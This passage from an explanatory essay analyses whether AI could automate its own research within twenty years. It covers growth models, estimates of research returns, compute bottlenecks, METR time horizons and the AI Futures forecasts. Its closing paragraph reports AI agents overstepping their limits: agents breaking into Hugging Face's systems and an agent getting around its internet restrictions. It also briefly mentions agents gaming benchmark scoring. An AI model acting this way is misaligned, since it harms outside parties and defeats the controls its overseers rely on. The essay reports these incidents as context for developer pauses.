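g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (λ − β) g₀ t)

When λ is greater than β, the denominator reaches zero after 1/((λ − β) g₀) years, and the growth rate becomes infinite. The table below shows three cases. In all three, β = 0.5 and efficiency initially doubles once a year, so g₀ = 0.693.

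| r | λ | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Growth in A by then | Formal end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | Never | Not applicable | None |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 13.0 years | Ten billion-fold | 14.4 years |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 2.9 years | About 170-fold | 3.2 years |

At r = 0.8 progress slows, but the growth rate takes 14.4 years to halve, and efficiency still rises about a thousandfold in that time. So very large improvements are possible even if r is below the threshold. At r = 1.2 the acceleration is hard to notice for years, with the pace only doubling after seven. For the pace to increase tenfold, software would have to become ten billion times more efficient on the same chips, and it is doubtful that it has that much room for improvement. r = 1.9 is more worrying because the same tenfold increase in pace requires only about a 170-fold gain in efficiency.

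Here too, the infinity need not be taken literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the date at which the model reaches infinity as a time before which something missing from the model must take over. Physical and computational limits will eventually push r below 1. The twenty-year claim depends on how much acceleration happens before then.

Papers define r differently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β, so the middle row of the table would have an r of 1.1 in his notation. The threshold is 1 in both versions, but copying a value from one into the other gives the wrong date. Even when r is defined as λ/β, it doesn't determine the date alone, because λ − β equals β(r − 1), so halving β while keeping r the same doubles the wait.

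### What the estimates of r show

A paper by 22 authors has recently drawn attention to this model. According to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, they include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who all wrote in a personal capacity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion driven by software alone is possible, and that governments should prepare for one.

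The values of r they use, about 1.2 to 1.9, are the central estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which estimated r from past progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. The 90% intervals for the three fields are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. An earlier survey, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI, also found mixed evidence, with r above 1 possible.

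The second number that readers may have seen, a tenfold speed-up in about a year and a half, is Chan and colleagues' own calculation. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings. They set the first at 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software alone is currently doubling the efficiency of training. They then add up nine doublings for convenience:

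4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that r stays constant, that AI has already taken over all the research and that nothing else slows progress. It also uses single values for λ and β, so the 17-month figure doesn't reflect the wide intervals around those estimates.

The result depends heavily on λ, which deserves more attention than it usually gets. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some effort and have to coordinate. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster. If λ were capped at 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since refitting the data with the cap would probably lower β too.

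A high λ also creates a problem at the moment of automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a research task lasting up to eight hours, so this would be equivalent to 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 would turn a thousandfold increase in researchers into progress almost 16,000 times faster, which is very hard to believe. Chan and colleagues avoid this by starting their calculation at today's pace. They acknowledge that the equation, which economists have checked against growth of a few per cent a year, may not hold for such large amounts of research labour.

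The true value of r could be higher or lower than estimated for several other reasons. The data come from a period in which companies were rapidly adding computing power, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have been possible only because of it. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains with a lot of computing power than with a little. r could therefore be lower on fixed hardware. It could also be higher, because most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run and count researchers without allowing for quality. If one brilliant researcher can do what a thousand mediocre ones can't, making AI more capable would add more research effort than the model assumes.

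Even counting the researchers is difficult. Ho and Whitfill use the number of people publishing papers in a field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work contributed. Another problem is that the estimates measure the efficiency of training new systems, whereas the argument concerns the size of an AI workforce, which depends more directly on the efficiency of running them.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to account for this uncertainty. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden ran a model of this kind many times, drawing parameter values from ranges that were partly guesswork. They estimated a chance of about 60% that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten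 years into less than one. These estimates assume that automation has already happened, so they bear more on the third link of the chain than on the twenty-year claim as a whole.

The estimates are less independent than they may appear, because some of the same researchers worked on several of the papers. Anson Ho worked on both the Epoch survey and the 2025 estimates of r, and Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote much of Forethought's work, are among the 22 authors. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more about what their systems can do, or they may be more inclined to believe in them. It isn't possible to tell from the interviews which explanation is right.

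### Whether the gains could last

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), philosopher David Thorstad argues that machines could become vastly more intelligent than people only if rapid growth continued for a long time. He argues that in most fields it doesn't, because ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear and physical constraints begin to matter. He thinks a claim of such sustained growth requires strong evidence, and that the philosophers who defend it, including Chalmers, offer very little.

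The record of other technologies supports him. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed many more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. But this weakens the growth model less than it may seem to, because β already represents ideas getting harder to find. The supply of researchers used to grow only as fast as people trained them, but in the closed loop it grows with the technology itself. Someone can therefore accept diminishing returns in every field and still consistently expect acceleration, if r is above 1.

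The model also requires much less growth than Thorstad's target does. Chan and colleagues calculate that efficiency must rise about 370-fold for progress to become ten times faster. They cite data showing that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, though some of that drop came from better hardware. Another 370-fold improvement would be large, but far from absurd given recent gains.

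Thorstad still has a good point about intelligence. Ord observes that a model in which A is efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI workers grows rapidly but each worker is no cleverer. He regards this as a lower bound, because the workers could research intelligence instead. However, there is no agreed way to convert a doubling of efficiency into a gain in capability. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". There is therefore some weak evidence for an explosion in efficiency, and much less evidence of how far intelligence would increase as a result.

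Walsh raises a related difficulty, which Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake". The deeper people go into a subject such as cognition, the more specialised knowledge each advance requires. β already covers a steady increase in difficulty, but if difficulty grew faster as the easier ideas ran out, β would rise and r would fall during the explosion. If r dropped to 1 after five doublings in the calculation above, progress would level off at a little under four times today's pace. That would be remarkable, but it would hardly compress years of progress into months.

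Walsh also argued in 2016 that deep learning had never improved itself, and that every advance in the algorithms had come from human ingenuity. That observation is now dated, because AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, although writing code under human direction is still far from running the research.

### Computing power and data

Researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting to use them.

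Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, researchers can get round the shortage, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or learning from smaller ones. Below 1, they need both inputs together, and adding researchers helps less and less. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case would require on fixed hardware:

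- If σ is above 1, the condition is the same as before, r greater than 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of computing power in research. With a weight of one half, r would have to exceed 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.
- If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves. In that case a constant team of humans could produce an explosion without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

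They then estimated σ from the behaviour of four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to this by buying far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, well within the range where an explosion is possible.

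Their other version of the model gave the opposite answer. It counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Since the largest models grew very quickly, each experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

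Neither number can settle the question, because the data consist of 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the key variable is largely assumed. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant in the version that counts them. They warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

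The disagreement is about whether small experiments are informative about large models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better algorithms make experiments and training runs more efficient, so the bottleneck could loosen as progress continues. But if researchers have to work near the frontier, the same algorithms also make frontier models effectively larger, which cancels out the gain. AI could still help by becoming better than people at predicting how large models will behave from small experiments. Researchers already extrapolate certain trends from very small models, but nobody knows whether this works for most of the ideas that matter.

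Even a σ below 1 wouldn't rule out a dangerous acceleration. Whitfill and Wu ask when growth can accelerate without limit, but the twenty-year claim requires only that years of progress fit into months. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how, when σ is below 1, progress approaches a maximum speed as the number of researchers rises towards infinity. This maximum is very sensitive to σ. If researchers and computing power have equal weight, progress can become 32 times faster with a σ of 0.83, enough to fit a year of progress into less than two weeks, but only twice as fast with a σ of 0.5.

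The supply of chips is also unlikely to stay fixed for twenty years. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two feedback loops besides the software loop, in which AI could help to design chips or to build more of them. If r is below 1 but the stock of chips grows steadily, the basic growth model predicts that software progress will settle at a steady rate instead of fading. That rate is r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of the chip stock, or four times when r is 0.8. Software progress could then be very fast, but it would not be an explosion because its pace would be steady.

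Data could be a further constraint. Chan and colleagues cite research projecting that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got round this by having AI attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass a test. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI can change some code and check whether the resulting system improves. It suits biology less well, because the test may be a slow and expensive experiment. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce AI that is superhuman at AI research but much less capable in other fields.

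### Work that stays slow

The growth model assumes that AI does all of the research. If people still do part of it, their part can limit the speed of the whole. Even if AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly, research would be only ten times faster if the remaining tenth took as long as before. Automating 99% would raise the limit to a hundred times. The last few tasks to be automated therefore affect the speed more than the first few dozen, and they are likely to be the hardest to automate.

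The best reply is that the limit keeps moving as AI takes over more tasks. A theoretical paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), shows that growth could in principle become explosive despite these bottlenecks if automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. Nobody has measured which parts of AI research will resist automation or how much they would slow down the rest.

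Some work takes time no matter who does it. A frontier training run, for example, can last three months or more. Ord calls the time needed to go once round the self-improvement loop the generation time. In the standard model this is effectively zero, since each improvement immediately helps with the next. In reality an AI system has to exist before it can help design its successor. Ord shows that if generation time can't fall below some minimum, efficiency can't reach infinity by a given date, even if every generation is a thousand times better than the last. Only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount.

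Ord proves more generally that progress can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Solomonoff's four-year argument meets both conditions. Walsh's example, in which each gain is half the previous one, fails the second, so its progress could not become explosive however short the generations were.

This matters less for the twenty-year claim than it might seem, because growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, and Ord considers such growth the default once one allows for discrete steps. The delays are a bigger problem for specific timetables. By the ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' calculation, efficiency is doubling about every two weeks. At that rate, a three-month training run would span six doublings, so either each run would have to deliver a roughly 64-fold improvement,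 or most of the progress would have to come from changes that don't require a new run. Developers already improve existing models after training, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either could go. Seventeen months therefore looks optimistic as a central estimate, even if r is about 1.4.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what the economy would look like if computers were about to cause runaway growth, then checked the statistics for signs of it. The crucial quantity in his model is also an elasticity of substitution, here between information and everything else. If the economy can increasingly replace labour with computing, productivity growth should accelerate and capital should take a rising share of national income. If it can't,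 cheap computing makes the remaining activities relatively more expensive, and they hold growth back.

Most of his tests gave evidence against an approaching singularity. The trends that did point towards one were moving so slowly that he put the crossing point many decades away, around a century on some calculations. This is useful evidence against the idea, which a reader of Kurzweil might have held, that ordinary computerisation was already taking the economy towards a singularity.

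Nordhaus's tests are much weaker evidence against a software loop. A company could automate its research within a year or two, long before national accounts showed any change in productivity or capital's share. His statistics also end before AI systems did much AI research. The tests are better suited to the later question of whether an explosion in AI capability would spread quickly through the rest of the economy. The activities he expects to hold growth back, such as construction and personal care, would still be there.

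### From the conditions to a date

In theory, progress would accelerate on fixed hardware only if r is above 1, thinking can substitute for computing power to a considerable extent, and any work left to people is a very small part of the total. None of the objections rules these conditions out, but the available estimates are too imprecise to show that they hold. Better estimates are possible, and Ho and Whitfill argue for experiments designed to produce them.

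Every calculation in the model starts from the day AI takes over the research, so the model can't predict that date, only how late it could be for the twenty-year claim to hold. If a tenfold speed-up counts as an explosion, full automation could arrive as late as the middle of 2045 using Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months. In the worked example with r = 1.9, it would have to arrive by early 2044. With r = 1.2 it would have to arrive by the end of 2033, and with r = 0.8 no date would be early enough for software alone to produce the speed-up in time.

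## Dates from trends and models

Forecasters usually estimate when AI will take over its own research by extending a trend. They choose a measure of what AI can do, fit a growth rate to its past values, decide what level would count as automation, and read off when the line gets there. If the measure now stands at H and doubles every D months, it reaches a target T after

D × log₂(T/H) months

Doubling the target adds only one doubling time, D, to the wait, but changing D changes the whole wait in proportion. The target is the hardest input to defend because no AI has yet run AI research alone, so there is no past case to show what such a system would score.

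### METR's time horizon

Many trend forecasts use the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times with the same instructions, and reviewers look for runs in which it gamed the scoring. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

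P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which (t/h)^k equals one quarter. The two horizons can differ greatly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

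The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI agent takes to do it, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

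From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter, but they depend on the period and the tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put it at around 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 before that. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. With the old tasks, the figures were 165 and 109 days.

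Some of the apparent acceleration came from changing the test. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR considers the new suite an improvement, but it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and found that a different reasonable choice would have given a somewhat different trend.

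The measure has also become less precise for the best models, because they now complete most of the tasks in the suite. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

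In November, METR published harder tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks are much longer, and some require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. This was a small test, but deciding what to measure is a large part of research.

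### From sixteen hours to a working year

If AI research counts as automated once AI can do tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours, then a 16-hour horizon must grow 125-fold, which is about seven doublings. The 80% horizon starts lower, at about 3.1 hours, and needs about 9.3 doublings. The dates below count from May 2026, when METR published its measurement of Mythos Preview.

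| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings | If it doubles every four months | If it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | A working year | 7.0 | 28 months: September 2028 | 49 months: June 2030 |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | A working year | 9.3 | 37 months: June 2029 | 65 months: October 2031 |
| 16 hours (50% success) | A forty-year career | 12.3 | 49 months: June 2030 | 86 months: July 2033 |

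All these dates are well within the twenty years. For the date in the first row to fall after the end of 2046, the horizon would have to double only once every 35 months, five times more slowly than in the older trend. The twenty-year claim therefore looks secure, at least for its first step, but only if the trend holds, the test tasks resemble real research, and the ability to do year-long tasks amounts to automation.

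The last assumption could fail in either direction. If a research manager splits a year-long project into week-long pieces, a much shorter horizon would be enough to automate most of the work. METR's tasks are supposed to resist that kind of splitting, but many real projects don't. On the other hand, an AI that fails half its year-long projects would still need someone to identify the failures. If people contribute by choosing the project, it might not be possible to express the target as a number of hours.

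### Whether the tasks resemble research

Critics of the chart mostly attack the second assumption. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar, that reliability is the main weakness of these systems, and that the graph covers only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR accepts much of this. Its contractors, like new employees, lack the background that regular staff have, so they probably take longer. Its agents also score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check is used.

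These objections affect the date less than the headline number. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the trend's starting point changes but its slope does not. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. Systematic errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates above by five to eight months. The slope could also be wrong if METR had abler people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

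METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies a rougher version of the method to work outside software, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found that time horizons in these domains followed similar exponential trends but differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

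Records from inside AI companies give a much lower starting point. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible assignments in the OpenAI data. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the horizon would still reach a working year after 12.9 doublings, in early 2031 if each doubling takes four months or in spring 2034 if each takes seven. If the growth rate is right, an error of more than thirtyfold in the starting point delays the date by only a few years.

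Naam thinks the growth rate is wrong as well. Data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16, doubling every 19 months. At that slower rate, the 80% horizon would reach year-long tasks in late 2046, almost exactly at the twenty-year deadline.

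The 80% calculation is very fragile, because it extends a line through two points to a success rate far above either. If the October figure for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the calculation would give a doubling every eight months. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide progress. But the calculation shows how METR and Naam can both be right about their own data. AI can improve quickly on tasks it used to fail while only slowly becoming reliable enough for people to stop checking its work.

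### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI tracks a second trend with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single number and does not require a time for each task. Epoch estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI estimates a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the index, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

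An index score doesn't indicate what a model can do, so forecasters convert it back into task lengths. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling about every 4.3 months, which agrees well with METR's recent figures. Reaching a horizon of one working year requires 9.3 doublings, or about 47 points, which would take a little over three years at that rate.

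The rate may since have risen, at least at one company. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and, in November, estimated that scores on the company's own version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports this as a change from about 15 points a year to about 29. At 29 points a year, the 47 points would take about 19 months. But under METR's other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the increase ranged from 1.1 times, which is almost no change, to 2.9 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caution that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

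The agreement between the index and the time horizon supports the arithmetic but is a weak independent check, because the rule of thumb comes from fitting one to the other and both rely heavily on problems with answers a computer can verify. Epoch found the clearest signs of acceleration in programming and mathematics, and warns that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way.

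### Biological anchors

Before these trends existed, the best-known attempt to forecast a date was based on computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on "biological anchors". She tried to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

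Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation the training would take. Her lowest estimate was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, and her highest was all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹. Between them were estimates for training artificial networks roughly as powerful as a brain. She then projected cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets to find the year in which each amount would become affordable. Finally, she weighted the estimates and combined them into a probability for every year.

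The method gave a median date of about 2050. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) reports that she had moved it to 2040 by 2022. The biological anchors constrain the estimate less than their name suggests, because they differ by 17 orders of magnitude and the median depends heavily on the weight given to each. The method's lasting contribution was to separate the computing power required from the computing power available, so that critics could dispute each part of the forecast.

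Cotra now works at METR and is far more worried about the near term. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing what a simple extrapolation would give, and she also called for far more and better evidence.

### The AI Futures model

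The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027 and superintelligence follows before the end of that year. The group's later forecasts come from a model that has a requirement and a supply, as Cotra's does, but in this model AI makes the supply grow faster.

The model's main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute would produce an "Automated Coder", which the group defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. As AI approaches that point, it speeds up software research, and effective compute grows faster. Separate parameters cover "research taste", the skill of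 choosing worthwhile experiments, which AI needs before it can replace researchers as well as programmers.

At first the group used METR's time horizon to set the requirement. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in this method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They didn't know which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They also disagreed with other forecasters about how far the trend would bend upwards, which can shift the date a great deal. They added one method based on AI companies' revenue and another, their favourite, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

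Their simple version of the uplift method shows how such a forecast works. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months would move the date to November 2027, while a present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would move it to spring 2030.

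All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. Their overall forecasts for an Automated Coder still differed, with medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Halstead left a 10% chance that it would arrive after January 2050, and Lifland a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070, so both gave more than a 10% chance that AI wouldn't even have automated coding within twenty years, by the end of 2046.

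The group has moved its dates in both directions. At the end of December 2025, it pushed them back. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that the new model put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, while Kokotajlo's own estimate was "around 2030". During 2026 the dates came forward again, slightly in August and then sharply in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. (How well *AI 2027* has matched events is a separate matter from these revisions.)

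The November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), focuses on the "Superhuman AI Researcher", a later milestone than the Automated Coder. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best ones in the world without AI. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

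They take METR's findings to mean that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and the median date among these was February 2027. The date was later when they also required the futures to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

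This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on one estimate of one company. The extrapolations can't count as separate confirmations, because they draw on overlapping data about Anthropic's recent progress. A result to which the model assigned such a low probability also suggests an error in the model, which filtering its simulations doesn't fix. The authors say that they published quickly and couldn't reach firm conclusions about where the model had failed. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, very little of it is left to attribute to AI, and much of the case for moving the date disappears. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi, who takes AI risk seriously, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

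Summaries also tend to omit that the forecasts are conditional. In August the authors said their dates assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", and the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A risk table needs a probability that accounts for possible slowdowns. If someone gave automation by 2046 an 80% chance at full speed and a 50% chance if governments intervened, and put the chance of intervention at one in three, the entry would be 70%.

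### What could bend the curves

METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a serious shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas that would slow progress in the next 12 months, though it said it wasn't confident of this. But spending on training can't triple every year, or grow at anything like that rate, until 2046. As an illustration, if the largest training run cost $1 billion, it would cost $59 trillion after ten years of tripling, around half of the world's annual output.

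Shortages of chips or electricity could impose a limit sooner. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a new factory, power station or grid connection takes years to build. A shortage would remove one of the two sources of growth in effective compute. Developers would still make progress by improving their algorithms, but that work might also slow, because researchers need chips for experiments.

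Cost also matters for individual tasks, but the time horizon doesn't measure it. In July 2026 METR tested AI on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. People needed roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The estimated horizons for six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300, and above that amount a person achieved more for the same money. Newer models may do better, but until they do, a company with a large budget has a reason to keep paying people even for work that an AI could sometimes complete.

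Toby Ord expects an appreciable slowdown in AI progress from 2027, partly because some recent gains came from sources that will soon run out. Developers used to spend a small fraction of their computing power on reinforcement learning, so they could increase it very quickly without increasing the total by much. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Letting models reason for longer has a similar drawback, since the developer or customer pays for the extra computation every time someone uses the model.

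A slowdown of this kind would delay the dates in the table by years, but they would still fall well before the end of 2046. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every four months until the end of 2027 and then doubles every two years, it would reach a working year in September 2036. It would miss the end of 2046 only if each doubling from 2028 onwards took more than four years. Ord's argument therefore counts strongly against forecasts of 2027 or 2028 but only weakly against the twenty-year claim.

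Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, makes the more basic objection that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. In his view, a system that learns mainly from text lacks the working model of the physical world that it needs to predict the consequences of its actions and plan. If he is right, the curves could flatten at a level that nobody can predict from the data so far, because a trend looks much the same before a plateau as before further growth. METR's poor results on judgement fit his view fairly well, although the continued gains in programming and mathematics don't. But AI research happens largely on computers, so a system might automate it without understanding much about the physical world. Twenty years is also long enough for researchers to develop another approach that works, and nobody could predict when from trends in today's models.

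AI developers can also decide to slow down, as some did in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that in August it paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the end of the month. This followed the discovery that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, and OpenAI announced a wider pause in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Even so, by early December Zvi's *AI #197* was describing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

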